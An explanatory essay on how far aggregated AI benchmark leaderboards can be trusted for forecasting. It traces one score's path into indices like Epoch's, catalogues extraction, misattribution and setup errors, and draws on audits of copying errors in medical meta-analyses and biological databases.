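# How trustworthy are aggregated leaderboards as inputs to AI forecasting?

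## What is an aggregated leaderboard, and how do forecasters use one?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks for AI models, with a rule for scoring the answers. Results appear in company announcements, research papers and the benchmark makers' own ranking pages. An aggregated leaderboard is a database that collects these scores for many models and from more than one source. Each entry records one result, with at least the model, benchmark, metric and score, and ideally also the source, date and test settings.

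People build these databases because no single publisher covers enough models over enough years. Companies report mainly on their own models and a few rivals, and a benchmark stops being useful once the best models get nearly everything right, so measuring progress over several years requires combining many tests from many publishers. Rerunning them all is expensive. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) estimates that repeating the roughly 230,000 results in its own database would cost about $221,000 with a mid-priced model. That estimate assumes short questions and one run each, which leaves out the most expensive kinds of test. Forecasters therefore mostly use numbers that someone else produced and a third party recorded.

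### One score, from test run to forecast

One example involves Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model that Anthropic updated on 22 October 2024, and GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard multiple-choice science questions.

The path starts with a test run. A harness, the software that puts the questions to the model and scores what comes back, needs settings: a prompt, a temperature (how much randomness goes into the model's choice of words), a number of repeats. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, makes this dependence explicit with an equation that amounts to

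$$\text{score} = f(\text{ability};\ \text{prompting},\ \text{budget},\ \text{judge}) + \text{noise}$$

Ability refers to one model on one date, the budget is the computing power the model may use to answer, and the judge is the procedure that grades the answers. The function f depends on the benchmark and its version. A leaderboard usually lists the model and benchmark names but omits most of the other information.

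Scores can already be misleading at this stage. Guessing on GPQA Diamond should earn about 25%, but Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, measured 15% for Yi-34B-Chat. The model had put answers in the wrong format, and Epoch's scoring gives no credit for those.

The model's developer then reports its own score, called a first-party result. Anthropic reported 65% for the new Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI ran the same model 16 times and got a third-party result of 55% on average, plus or minus 3 points. Epoch attributes the gap to evaluation settings but cannot trace it further, because people who run benchmarks often don't report the prompt and temperature they used. Developers also choose which test results to publish.

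Then a compiler enters the number in a database, which may list 65, 55, or both on separate lines. The compiler can mistype the number, but is more likely in this case to file it under the wrong model, because Anthropic had released a different model in June 2024 that was also called Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The score may then go from the database into an index. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks into a single capability scale. Epoch AI fits the scale with an item response model, which estimates the models' ability and the tests' difficulty together from incomplete results. Before the fit, Epoch rescales multiple-choice scores so that guessing counts as zero. On that scale 55% becomes 0.40 and 65% becomes 0.53, so the ten-point disagreement grows to thirteen. Epoch lists GPQA Diamond among the benchmarks it runs itself, so the index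 should use Epoch's own score here. Fourteen of the 59 benchmarks in the index lack this safeguard because their scores come from developers' reports. One of them is MMLU, a broad exam of school and professional subjects.

The October model scored 134.29 on the index, with a 90% interval from 129.85 to 138.73. That made it, for a few weeks, the best non-reasoning model (one that answers without a long stretch of intermediate working). It therefore belongs in what forecasters call a frontier series, the sequence of best scores to date. Epoch AI estimated that the non-reasoning frontier grew by 6 points a year. A weakness of frontier series, compared with averages, is that a wrongly high score can enter and stay, while a wrongly low one tends to be left out.

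### Who produces the numbers

Compilers differ most in where their numbers come from. Papers With Code was a wiki whose contributors copied results from papers by hand into tables, one for each combination of task, dataset and metric. Coursera, citing one of the site's creators, puts its size at more than 18,000 papers and 1,500 leaderboards. Meta retired it in July 2025. According to CodeSOTA's *Papers With Code alternative* (2026), the address now leads to a page of trending papers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and a frozen archive preserves the old tables. CodeSOTA hopes to succeed Papers With Code, so its account of the closure also promotes its own site.

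Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, states in its *Capability Indexes Methodology* that it runs every component benchmark itself before combining the scores. Its main Intelligence Index, at version 5.0.1, is a weighted average of nine evaluations in four equally weighted categories. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* sets the temperature at 0 for non-reasoning models and 0.6 for reasoning models, unless the developer recommends another value. That exception is sensible, but it means that test conditions can differ somewhat between models. Scores also depend on the version of the index. In August 2026, with version 4.1.1, Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded the models that grade answers, and scores rose slightly although the models under test had not changed.

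Epoch AI's Benchmarking Hub combines Epoch's own evaluations with results from other sources. Of the 59 benchmarks that feed the ECI, Epoch runs 13 itself, takes 32 from external leaderboards and fills in the other 14, which are mostly older, from developers' reports. Epoch AI's *A more systematic and transparent AI benchmarking hub* (2025) explains that Epoch stores the prompt, response and score for each question in its own runs. For outside results, Epoch provides a source and a link, and relies on the benchmark's creators to have verified the submissions.

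Batzner and colleagues describe Every Eval Ever, a crowdsourced database. Contributors submit files in a common format, a program checks that the required fields are present, and a maintainer reviews the files. By May 2026 the database covered 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. A label on each record shows whether the evaluator was the model's developer, an independent party or the contributor. Nobody edits a record after acceptance. Corrections are added as new records, and the old record links to the new one. However, 71% of the evaluation runs come from one organisation, alphaXiv, a platform built around research preprints.

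LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, has no answer key. Visitors enter a prompt, compare two models' answers and vote for the better one, and the site turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. Costa describes the result as a measure of "perceived comparative usefulness under a changing prompt population", rather than of the share of questions a model gets right. Epoch AI leaves ratings of this type out of the ECI, whose method needs scores between 0 and 1.

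Artificial Analysis and LMArena collect tests and votes rather than other people's results, but their numbers are included in databases that do collect other people's results. For example, Every Eval Ever holds 8,104 runs from Artificial Analysis. LLM Reference, an unsigned aggregator, took a score for OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol from Epoch's data download after finding a lead on another site, Benchmark Heaven. Two leaderboards may therefore agree because one copied the other or both copied a third.

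### What an entry holds

Epoch's documentation gives enough detail to set out its result for the October 2024 model in full.

| Field | Recorded value |
|---|---|
| Model | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, version of 22 October 2024 |
| Benchmark | GPQA Diamond |
| Metric | Share of correct answers, mean of 16 runs |
| Score | 0.55 ± 0.03 |
| Evaluator | Epoch AI (third party) |
| Harness | Inspect, an open-source library from the UK government |
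| Prompt | Asks for step-by-step reasoning, gives no worked examples; empty system prompt |
| Temperature | Default of the model's programming interface |
| Scoring rule | No credit for an answer in the wrong format |

Many tables would reduce this to one line:

| Model | Benchmark | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPQA | 55 |

The short line could refer to either of two models, doesn't specify whether the 	score is for the Diamond subset or the full question set, and leaves out the margin of error. If a second line beside it lists Anthropic's 65, a reader can't tell whether one of the figures is a typing error, they belong to different models, or both are right.

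Most real entries fall between these extremes. LLM Reference lists a GPQA Diamond score of 94.2 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. A note in the row identifies the table in Moonshot's launch announcement that contains the score, and gives the temperature and reasoning effort. Yet the harness and evaluator fields both read "Not recorded", even though it is clear from the note that Moonshot reported the score itself. A person reading the row would catch this, but a forecaster's script that filters on the evaluator field would miss it.

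Batzner and colleagues measured how often such fields are filled across the 31 formats in their database. The model's name is always given. Temperature and the limit on answer length each appear in 23% of rows on average. The platform the model ran on appears in 27% when each format counts equally, but it is missing or unknown in about 98% of all rows. The database is very large, but it contains whatever people happened to contribute, so these averages describe it better than they describe the whole field.

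### Five sources of error

An *extraction error* is a recorded value that differs from what the source reports. For example, a compiler might type 56 where Anthropic's announcement had 65.

*Misattribution* means assigning an unaltered value to the wrong model, version, benchmark, metric or source, as when someone copies a number from the neighbouring column of a results table. Some databases do this by design. AI Stats, another unsigned aggregator, lists 92.8% on GPQA Diamond for both GPT 5.4, released in March 2026, and GPT 5 Pro, released in August 2025. It notes that it inferred the second score from the first as a "family alias", but someone who downloads only dates and scores will date the capability seven months too early.

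Deciding which differently written names refer to the same model, benchmark or metric is called entity matching. It can also fail by treating one model as two. Batzner and colleagues' list of the most-tested models has separate entries for "Claude-3.5-Sonnet" and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet", with about 600 runs each.

A *setup difference* is a difference in prompt, tools, computing budget or scoring that makes two correct scores incomparable. Batzner and colleagues cite two correctly copied MMLU scores for LLaMA 65B, an early open model from Meta: 63.7 with one harness and 48.8 with another. With newer systems, a score listed under one model's name may also come partly from another model. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on the expert-knowledge test HLE, 9% of the tasks fell back to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

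*Faults in the benchmark*, such as wrong answer keys and broken tasks, affect every score on the test, however carefully anyone ran the test or copied the score. The first version of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, had an error rate of 43% in its three lower tiers, and Epoch AI rescales the old scores to account for this.

*Selective recording* means that a database leaves out results that would have changed the conclusions drawn from it. Epoch AI accepts that developers may cherry-pick the results they report, and counters this by running its own evaluations and including independent leaderboards that publish regardless of outcome. Compilers also choose which results to keep. When a model has scores at several levels of effort, Epoch keeps the highest to capture the upper end of what the model can do. This is defensible, but a trend through these scores shows models'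 best performance rather than their performance in typical use.

These distinctions matter because different checks catch different errors. Comparing an entry with its source reveals extraction errors and most misattributions. It doesn't reveal a setup difference or a bad answer key, because the source reports the same number. It also can't reveal selective recording, because an omitted result has no entry to compare.

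### What forecasters do with the data

Forecasters most often use an aggregated leaderboard to fit a trend. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, names Epoch AI and the evaluation group METR as organisations that compile datasets and extrapolate from them. It stresses that the method depends on data quality and on whether the benchmarks measure what they should. Epoch, for example, has published a trend line through its own index. The frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models. The series ends with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026 and which scores 162.48. If the frontier keeps rising from there at the same rate, it will reach about 170 at the end of 2026.

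Developers can also use scores in threshold rules, where a score above a set level triggers an action, such as a further safety review before release. They need not apply these rules to a public leaderboard directly, but they can use public data in their internal measures. *Epoch AI*, an unsigned reference page about the organisation, reports that Anthropic adapted Epoch's index for internal use, with about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public dataset, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. The internal and public benchmarks overlap so little that the two sets of scores are not directly comparable.

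Finally, forecasters use leaderboards to settle forecasts. One example is *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?*, a question on Manifold, a play-money prediction market. At one point, traders gave the highest probability, 28%, to the range from 170 to 175, which is also where the extended trend line falls. The question resolves to the highest score that Epoch reports as of 31 December 2026. If Epoch changes its method or its set of benchmarks before then, the person who resolves the question uses the newest official scores and may adjust them if their meaning has changed.

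## How often are results copied wrongly when published studies are compiled?

Researchers in medicine and psychology have compiled results from other people's studies for decades, and some have checked how accurately those results were copied. The compilers usually write a systematic review, which gathers all the studies on one question. Many reviews include a meta-analysis, an average of the studies' results that gives more weight to the more precise studies. To produce that average, someone has to find the right number in each paper and enter it in a table, much as a leaderboard's compiler does with benchmark scores. Someone else can later check the table against the papers.

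For *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality*, Mathes, Klaßen and Pieper (2017) searched the literature up to December 2016. They found six relevant studies, four of which measured how often errors occur. Their abstract gives a rate of "up to 50%". The more familiar range, 8 to 63% for outcome data (a trial's results, as opposed to details such as its length), comes from a later summary of the same four studies by Büchter, Weise and Pieper (2020), in *Development, testing and use of data extraction forms in systematic reviews*.

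### Why the rates run from 8% to 63%

The lowest error rates come from Carroll, Scope and Kaltenthaler (2013), *A case study of binary outcome data extraction across three systematic reviews*. They treated their own review of hip replacement as correct and compared two other reviews with it on three outcomes. All three reviews included the same eight trials. Between 8% and 17% of values were inaccurate, depending on the review and the outcome. For 8% to 42% of values, the reviewers had picked a different result from the same paper.

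The highest estimate comes from Gøtzsche and colleagues (2007), who checked 27 medical meta-analyses that used standardized mean differences. This measure is the gap between two groups' average results divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a moderate one. Two people re-extracted the data from two randomly chosen trials in each meta-analysis. In 17 of the 27 (63%), the meta-analysis had an error in its data for at least one of the two trials.

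The 8% is a share of individual values, while the 63% is the share of meta-analyses with an error in at least one of the two trials checked. If errors were independent, that would mean a 39% chance of an error in each trial. The rate also depends on how large a discrepancy counts as an error. In 10 of the 27 meta-analyses (37%), a recorded effect was off by more than 0.1, which implies a rate of about 21% per trial under the same assumption. Mathes and colleagues miscopied this result in their review of copying errors, attaching the 0.1 threshold to the 63% figure.

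Jones and colleagues (2005) counted how many reviews contained data-handling errors of any type. A statistician rechecked reviews from one group within Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of medical treatments. Carroll and colleagues give the result as 20 of 34 reviews (59%), while Mathes and colleagues give it as half and mention that the study covered 42 reviews. The two versions probably use different denominators, since 20 is close to half of 42.

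The remaining study in the group of four compared extractors with each other, since it had no correct answer to check them against. Experienced methodologists and PhD students extracted data for the same 10 meta-analyses, and two people counted as agreeing if their results differed by less than 0.1. They agreed on 53% of trials but only 31% of pooled results (the averages across trials). The 47% disagreement on trials is not an error rate, because although some of it was error, a trial may also report several scales, time points and control groups, and the extractors chose differently among them.

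Even 63% isn't a ceiling. Carroll and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the error rate for outcomes reached 77%.

### Errors per value and errors per dataset

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Validity of data extraction in evidence synthesis practice of adverse events*, made a much larger check. They counted errors at three levels: 201 systematic reviews of adverse events (side effects and other harms), the 829 meta-analyses in those reviews, and the 10,386 trial records in the meta-analyses. The reviews were published between 2015 and the start of 2020. Each record gave the number of people in the treatment and control groups and how many in each group had the adverse event. Xu and colleagues compared these numbers with the original papers, the trial registry and drug companies' websites. They counted an error when the data did not match a source, unless the reviewers reported getting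 the data from the trial's authors.

By this definition, 17.0% of the trial records had an error, as did 66.8% of the meta-analyses and 85.1% of the reviews. All three percentages are based on the same errors. A meta-analysis counts as faulty if any of its trial records has an error, and a review does if any of its meta-analyses is faulty.

The arithmetic behind this is simple. If a share *e* of entries is wrong, and errors fall independently, then a dataset of *n* entries contains at least one error with probability

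$$1-(1-e)^n$$

If each entry has a 2% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is 18% for 10 entries, 64% for 50, and more than 99.9% for 500. Nearly every large database will therefore contain errors, even if its compilers were careful. A forecaster learns very little from hearing that a leaderboard has mistakes, and needs to know the error rate per entry and which entries are wrong.

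In practice, errors cluster in some meta-analyses more than others. The meta-analyses that Xu and colleagues checked had 12.5 trials on average. With an error rate of 17% per trial, the formula predicts at least one error in about 90% of meta-analyses of that size, but they found at least one in only 67%. Differences in the number of trials explain part of the gap, since the prediction for a meta-analysis of five trials, the smallest they accepted, is only 61%. The rest is probably because some compilers are more careful than others or have clearer papers to work from.

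Psychology provides more direct evidence of clustering. *Reproducibility of individual effect sizes in meta-analyses in psychology* (Maassen, van Assen and colleagues, 2020) sampled 500 effect sizes from 33 meta-analyses published in 2011 and 2012. Two coders recalculated each effect size from the original papers, which took more than 500 hours. They counted a published value as reproduced if their own result was within 0.025 of it for a correlation, or within 0.049 for a standardized mean difference.

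Maassen and colleagues reproduced 276 of the 500 results, or 55%. The other 45% were not all mistakes. In 74 cases (15%), the recalculation gave a different answer. In 96 (19%), the coders could not tell which result the compilers had used or what they had done with it, and in 54 (11%), the original paper lacked the necessary information. The sample overrepresented outliers by design, and after correcting for that, they estimated that 37% could not be reproduced.

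The share of sampled effect sizes that could be reproduced ranged from none to all, depending on the meta-analysis. Maassen and colleagues fitted a model that allows for this variation and estimated a 54% chance of reproducing a single effect size, 17% for all of a set of five, and 8% for all of a set of ten. If errors were independent, the chances for sets of five and ten would be 4.5% and 0.2%. The error rate in a crowdsourced leaderboard may similarly depend heavily on who entered the results, in which case an error-free sample from one contributor would be weak evidence about another's entries.

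The coders failed to reproduce 57% of standardized mean differences but only 33% of correlations. Compilers usually have to calculate a standardized mean difference from several numbers, whereas they can often just copy a correlation. Benchmark scores can often be copied too, so the rate for correlations is probably the more relevant one.

The medical figures can be narrowed in the same way. Of the 1,762 faulty trial records that Xu and colleagues found, 867 contained wrong numbers and 33 had correct numbers assigned to the wrong group, together 8.7% of all the records. In most of the others, either the source of the reviewers' figures was unclear or the reviewers had assumed that no adverse events occurred. Each record has four numbers, so if errors in them are independent, 8.7% per record suggests an error rate of roughly 2% per number. Xu and colleagues' own extractors, who were working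 on a study of extraction errors, had error rates between 0.5% and 5.4% before double-checking.

In *Evaluation of the replicability of systematic reviews with meta-analyses* (2026), Hamilton, McKenzie and colleagues describe how two experienced reviewers repeated 10 medical meta-analyses without seeing the original results. Across 40 study reports, they found 27 discrepancies with the original data, but only three were errors by the original reviewers. Nobody could explain one of the others, and the rest came from differences in software, reading values off graphs, and vague rules about which result to use. Hamilton and colleagues call their rate of 3 in 27 (11%) consistent with the 17% that Xu and colleagues found. However, 11% is a share of discrepancies, and the comparable share of reports is 3 of 40 (7.5%). The sample was also small and favourable, because only 10 of 300 candidate reviews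 met the entry conditions, most of which concerned complete reporting.

Compilers now also use AI to extract data. For *An Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Umbrella Review of Eating Disorder Meta-Analyses (2020–2025)*, published in November 2026, two people checked 1,075 AI-extracted fields from 25 reviews and found 92.8% of them accurate. Accuracy was 96.7% for sample sizes, 94.6% for effect estimates and 90.2% for the number of studies. At the overall error rate of about 7% per field, 96% of reviews would have at least one wrong field among their 43 if errors were independent.

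The largest recent check outside medicine is in ecology. In *Reliability of meta-analyses in ecology and evolution*, Pollo, Lagisz and colleagues (2025) re-extracted 5,703 effect sizes from 246 papers used in 41 meta-analyses on animals' sexual signals, such as bright plumage. They had enough matching values to test 30 of the meta-analyses, and in 14 of those the recorded and re-extracted values agreed on average. Compilers had also missed an average of 16% of the relevant results in the papers they used.

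The matching was difficult because none of the 41 meta-analyses gave the page, table or figure from which a number came. Medical reviewers don't document their work much better. Büchter, Weise and Pieper (2021), in *Reporting of methods to prepare, pilot and perform data extraction*, found that 38% of 152 reviews from 2020 fully stated what data the reviewers had extracted.

### The mistakes people make

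One common mistake in calculating effect sizes is to confuse the standard deviation with the standard error. The standard error measures the uncertainty of an average and equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of people, n. Papers often print one or the other after a plus-or-minus sign. A compiler who divides by the standard error instead of the standard deviation makes the effect too large by a factor of √n, which is 5 for a group of 25.

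*With Great Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Kadlec, Sainani and Nimphius, 2022) describes a strength-training study in which one group of athletes increased their average squat from 123 to 148 kg. With the correct standard deviation of 7.7 kg and a small correction for sample size, the effect size is 3.1. The compilers used the standard error, 1.7 kg, instead and recorded 14.1, which would mean an average improvement of about 110 kg in eight weeks.

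Kadlec and colleagues then examined 20 of the most highly cited meta-analyses in the field and found the same confusion in 45% of them. The true share may be higher, since five of the papers did not report individual effects and they looked mainly at the largest values in the others. This mistake produced 60% of all the effects above 3.0.

Most of the errors in the medical and ecological studies have a close counterpart in leaderboards.

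| Mistake | How it looks in a meta-analysis | Leaderboard counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong statistic | Standard error taken for standard deviation | Best-of-several-attempts score entered as a single-attempt score |
| Wrong arm | Group sizes of 55 and 53 entered the wrong way round | Score entered in the row of the neighbouring model |
| Wrong outcome | 482 people who stopped treatment entered as heart failure cases, when the true number was 68 | Score copied from the next benchmark's column |
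| Wrong time point | Result taken from a different follow-up visit | Score from an earlier version of the model |
| Wrong sign | Negative relationship entered as positive | Error rate entered as accuracy |
| Assumed zero | Unreported infections entered as no infections | Missing score entered as 0% |
| Double entry | Two papers about one trial entered as two trials | One model listed under two spellings |

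The cases with numbers are from Xu and colleagues. Pollo and colleagues noticed many effects recorded at about the right size but with the opposite sign. A sign error can be worse than an ordinary slip, because an effect of 0.5 entered as −0.5 is off by 1.0.

Authors also make mistakes when copying their own results. *Numerical results in Cochrane systematic reviews* (2000) compared the text of 90 reviews with the output of the software that had calculated their results, and found errors or omissions in 36. These included miscopied digits, duplicated results and one type of ratio reported as another.

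### How far errors move the pooled result

Corrections usually changed the pooled result only a little. Xu and colleagues reran 288 meta-analyses that contained errors they could correct. The estimated effect changed by at least 20% in 37 of them (12.8%) and by at least 50% in 13 (4.5%). It reversed direction in 10 (3.5%) and gained or lost statistical significance in 19 (6.6%). They excluded meta-analyses with ambiguous errors because the correct numbers couldn't be determined.

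Maassen and colleagues reran their 33 meta-analyses on the sampled values. The pooled effect, its margin of error or the estimated variation between studies changed noticeably in 13, but no pooled effect gained or lost statistical significance. In one of the larger shifts, three of 11 values were badly wrong, and correcting them reduced the pooled effect from 0.35 to 0.23. These results probably understate the errors, because the coders kept the recorded value when a paper lacked information and chose the value closest to it when several could have been meant.

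Other checks mostly agree. In the hip replacement reviews, the pooled relative risks (the risk in one group divided by the risk in the other) moved by 0.01 to 0.05. Jones and colleagues reported that every data-handling error changed a summary result but none affected a review's conclusions. After Hamilton and colleagues fixed their own mistakes in their replication, five of 10 pooled results still differed from the originals by more than 10%, in the estimate or the width of its margin of error, but none differed in direction or significance.

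Pollo and colleagues corrected wrong values and added missed results in 41 ecology meta-analyses. In five, the overall finding changed between a clear effect and no clear effect. For many of the meta-analyses, they had rechecked only a fraction of the sources. Fifteen had enough rechecked papers to analyze those papers alone, and the finding changed in three of them.

Other checks are less reassuring. Gøtzsche and colleagues fully recalculated the 10 meta-analyses in which they had found a trial off by more than 0.1, and seven of the pooled results were also off by more than 0.1. One of the papers was later retracted. Hamilton and colleagues summarise a study by Ford and colleagues (2010), which rechecked 16 meta-analyses of drugs for irritable bowel syndrome and found that significance reversed in four. Ford and colleagues had corrected the choice of trials as well as 80 extraction errors,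 so miscopied data may not account for all of the change. *A Verification Report of Three Meta‐Analyses in Transcranial Direct‐Current Stimulation—Motor Learning Research* (2026), on electrical brain stimulation, gives Ford's result as four of eight meta-analyses, but eight was the number of reviews, so the reported rate is double the actual one.

Errors usually have a limited effect because a meta-analysis is a weighted average. If study *i* has weight *wᵢ* and somebody records its result too high by an amount δ, the pooled result rises by

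$$\frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j}\,\delta$$

when the weights themselves are right. Kop and Chapman, in *Editorial Comment on Firth et al. (2019)*, make this point in words: the damage is proportional to the study's weight. Errors in opposite directions also partly cancel. Of the effect sizes that Maassen and colleagues recalculated, 162 came out larger than the recorded value and 165 smaller.

Neither protection is reliable. When events are rare, miscounting by one can matter a great deal. Xu and colleagues give the example of a trial with two deaths in the treatment group and one in an equally large control group. Recording one death in each group would hide the doubled risk. Errors also don't cancel if the compilers make the same mistake throughout. *Inflated effect estimates for vitamin D supplementation* (2024) reanalyzes a meta-analysis whose compilers had calculated effects wrongly and counted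 one placebo group twice. After the corrections, the pooled effect was much smaller and no longer significant.

A single extreme value can also affect a result even after averaging. In the strength-training data, Kadlec and colleagues found that the correlation between gains in squat strength and improvements in sprint times fell from 0.77 to 0.56 in size after they corrected several faults, and they attribute the drop mainly to removing the value of 14.1. A frontier series uses the highest score instead of an average. In a table of 50 equally weighted scores, an entry that is ten points too high raises the average by 0.2 points, but it raises the maximum by the full ten if its correct score was already the highest.

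## How often do curated databases attach a fact to the wrong item or source?

A compiler can copy a number correctly but file it under the wrong name. This error was rare in the trial records that Xu and colleagues checked, but each of those records had only two groups to mix up. Biology databases are a closer comparison for leaderboards that cover thousands of models, because they cover thousands of genes, proteins and chemicals, many with similar names.

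### Facts that experts enter by hand

EcoCyc is a database about the bacterium *E. coli*, and the *Candida* Genome Database covers a group of yeasts. For both, biologists with doctorates read papers and enter facts about genes, with a citation for each fact. In *Curation accuracy of model organism databases*, Keseler, Skrzypek and colleagues (2014) measured how often the facts match their sources. They used eight checkers who did not work for the database they were checking. Each checker took randomly chosen genes, selected up to five facts about each gene, and looked for those facts in the cited papers.

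The checkers reported 21 errors in 633 facts (3.3%). The databases' curators then reviewed these cases and, with the checkers' agreement, reduced the count to 10 (1.6%). Some of the cleared facts were in the cited paper, where the checker had missed them. Four others were true, but the evidence was in a different paper. Keseler and colleagues did not count these four as errors because they would not mislead a biologist. They are still misattributions, and including them gives 14 errors (2.2%). Keseler and colleagues also cite an earlier check of protein interaction data that found an error rate of 3.8%.

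Some of the errors were descriptions that curators had added to the wrong gene. In another case, they had credited ArtQ, one part of a molecular transporter, with an activity of the whole transporter. A leaderboard's compiler makes the same kind of mistake by crediting one model with a score that several models produced together.

### Labels that software infers

Most proteins in public databases have never been tested in a laboratory to find out what they do. Software usually labels them by copying the label of a similar protein. *Annotation Error in Public Databases* (Schnoes, Brown and colleagues, 2009) examined 7,255 protein sequences that four databases had labelled as belonging to 37 families of enzymes (proteins that drive chemical reactions) for which good experimental evidence exists. The study counted a sequence as mislabelled unless it matched both the broad group and the specific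 family, contained the parts essential to the reaction, and scored above a similarity cutoff for that family.

In Swiss-Prot, which experts curate by hand, the error rate was at or near zero for four of the six broad groups. In the other three databases, average error rates ranged from a few percent to 63%, depending on the group. For 10 of the 37 families, more than 80% of the labels were wrong in at least one database. Later laboratory tests of 27 of the proteins supported the method, agreeing with its results in 26 cases.

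About 85% of the errors in GenBank NR, the database that Schnoes and colleagues studied most closely, were labels more specific than the evidence allowed. The evidence indicated only the general kind of enzyme, but the software assigned an exact function. A comparable leaderboard error would be an entry that names the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet when its source gives only "Claude 3.5 Sonnet".

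These figures exaggerate what hand curation achieves on its own. Schnoes and colleagues chose groups of similar-looking proteins that do different jobs, which are hard for software to tell apart, and Swiss-Prot favours heavily studied proteins. Other estimates of error rates in curated data are much higher. *Estimating the annotation error rate of curated GO database sequence annotations* cites rates of 6.8% to 8% for protein and gene names in curated bacterial genomes, and 33% to 43% for Swiss-Prot itself. The Swiss-Prot estimate covers five types of annotation, whereas Schnoes and colleagues looked only at enzyme function, so an error rate for Swiss-Prot is hard to interpret without knowing which types of annotation it covers.

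Some of the most alarming numbers come from narrow or unusual samples. *Experimental and computational investigation of enzyme functional annotations uncovers misannotation* describes laboratory tests of 122 sequences from a single enzyme class. The researchers inferred from these tests that at least 78% of the class may be mislabelled. By contrast, Caspi, Wilson-Mortier and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of the impact of manual curation in BioCyc*, found that curators changed the stated function of about 13% of proteins in 10 bacterial genomes labelled by software. That figure isn't an error rate, because it includes cases in which curators replaced "hypothetical protein" with a definite function.

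Incomplete identifiers can also attach facts to the wrong item. Biologists give each enzyme reaction a four-part code, but sometimes they know only the first parts. *ENZYMAP*, a paper on changes in enzyme labels, reports that the metabolic pathway database KEGG had 135 *E. coli* genes with partial codes and linked 58 of them to the wrong reactions. Matching on a partial code merges all the reactions that share it, much as matching on "GPQA" merges the full question set with the Diamond subset.

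### Measured values in drug databases

Databases of drug measurements resemble leaderboards more closely than protein labels do. An entry in ChEMBL, for example, records how strongly a compound acts on a protein in a particular test. The compound corresponds to the model, the protein and test to the benchmark, and the measured strength to the score.

Tiikkainen and colleagues (2013), in *Estimating error rates in bioactivity databases*, compared ChEMBL with two other databases whose curators had worked from the same documents. They looked for entries on which two databases agreed and the third differed. Papadatos, Gaulton and colleagues (2015) explain in *Activity, assay and target data curation and quality in the ChEMBL database* that the third database differed most often in the compound, then the protein, then the value. *Exploring G Protein-Coupled Receptors (GPCRs) Ligand Space via Cheminformatics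 Approaches*, a review of drug design methods, gives the estimated error rates as 5% to 7% for compounds and 1% to 2% for values.

These curators attached a number to the wrong compound several times as often as they got the number wrong, so checking only whether the digits match would miss most of the errors in these databases. The ratio is probably smaller for leaderboards, since drawing a molecule leaves more room for mistakes than typing a model's name.

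*RUBY* (2026), Genesis Molecular AI's report on a model that predicts drug potency, describes a newer and much larger audit, in which AI agents compared records in ChEMBL and another database, BindingDB, with the original papers and patents. About 1.24 million records came from documents that the agents could check, and they marked 31,585 of those (2.5%) for reassignment to a different protein. They removed another 486,600 (39%). Most of the removed records were in groups that the audit dropped whole because at least a fifth of the sampled compounds had errors, so the 39% is not an error rate.

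The databases listed 885 values from one patent under flap endonuclease 1, although the inventors had tested their compounds on FLAP, an unrelated protein with a similar name. Even if every value was accurate, values filed under the wrong protein are useless for studying either one.

Few users notice such errors, or few report them. BindingDB receives fewer than 10 error reports a year, which its team calls encouraging in *BindingDB in 2024*. EcoCyc gets about six a year. Given what the audits found, a low number of error reports is very weak evidence that a database is accurate.

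### How copying spreads an error

The FLAP mistake began in BindingDB, and ChEMBL copied it when importing BindingDB's patent data. Comparing the two databases would not have revealed the mistake, because they agreed.

Suppose three databases each have a 5% chance of assigning a given value to the wrong item. If their errors are independent, at least two will be wrong about the same value 0.7% of the time, and even then they will seldom assign it to the same wrong item. If two of them copy the third, all three will make the same error 5% of the time. A majority vote therefore removes most errors when the databases are independent, but none when two copy the third. The comparison by Tiikkainen and colleagues also misses shared errors, because it detects an error only when the databases differ.

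Copying between database entries is usually hard to prove, but a shared spelling mistake sometimes reveals it. Promponas, Iliopoulos and Ouzounis (2015), in *Annotation inconsistencies beyond sequence similarity-based function prediction*, found 99 protein entries with the word "Putaitve", a misspelling of "putative". Many of the proteins were related, which suggests that software had copied the typo along with the label. They also describe a more harmful error, in which a fungal protein entered the databases in May 2010 with a description that wrongly joined two different proteins. By April 2014, four entries for similar proteins in other fungi carried the wrong half of that description.

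Schnoes and colleagues found that almost none of the sequences submitted to GenBank NR in 1993 were mislabelled, but about 40% of those submitted in 2005 were. They attribute part of the rise to copying, and cite a mislabelled protein with 11 close relatives that had the same wrong label. When they rechecked 111 of the mislabelled sequences, curators or submitters had corrected only three. GenBank NR is an archive, so only the people who submitted a record can change it.

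Goudey, Geard and colleagues (2022), in *Propagation, detection and correction of errors using the sequence database network*, explain why errors are so hard to repair. Sequence databases take data from one another in loops, and many records don't include the source of a label, so someone who fixes the original has no list of the copies. Even a curator who knows where an error came from may have to wait for the source database to correct it. *Will the chemical probes please stand up?* describes how the compilers of one collection of drug compounds reported errors to the databases they had used, and found that some databases fixed them much faster than others.

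Copying can also make one measurement look like several. Chemists often include earlier results for well-known drugs in their own tables, and Papadatos and colleagues flagged 64,860 ChEMBL records as likely repeats of this kind. In one case, researchers had quoted their own earlier values in the wrong units, so the database contained two sets of results that differed by a factor of 1,000. AI companies create the same risk when they reprint a rival's score beside their own in launch announcements.

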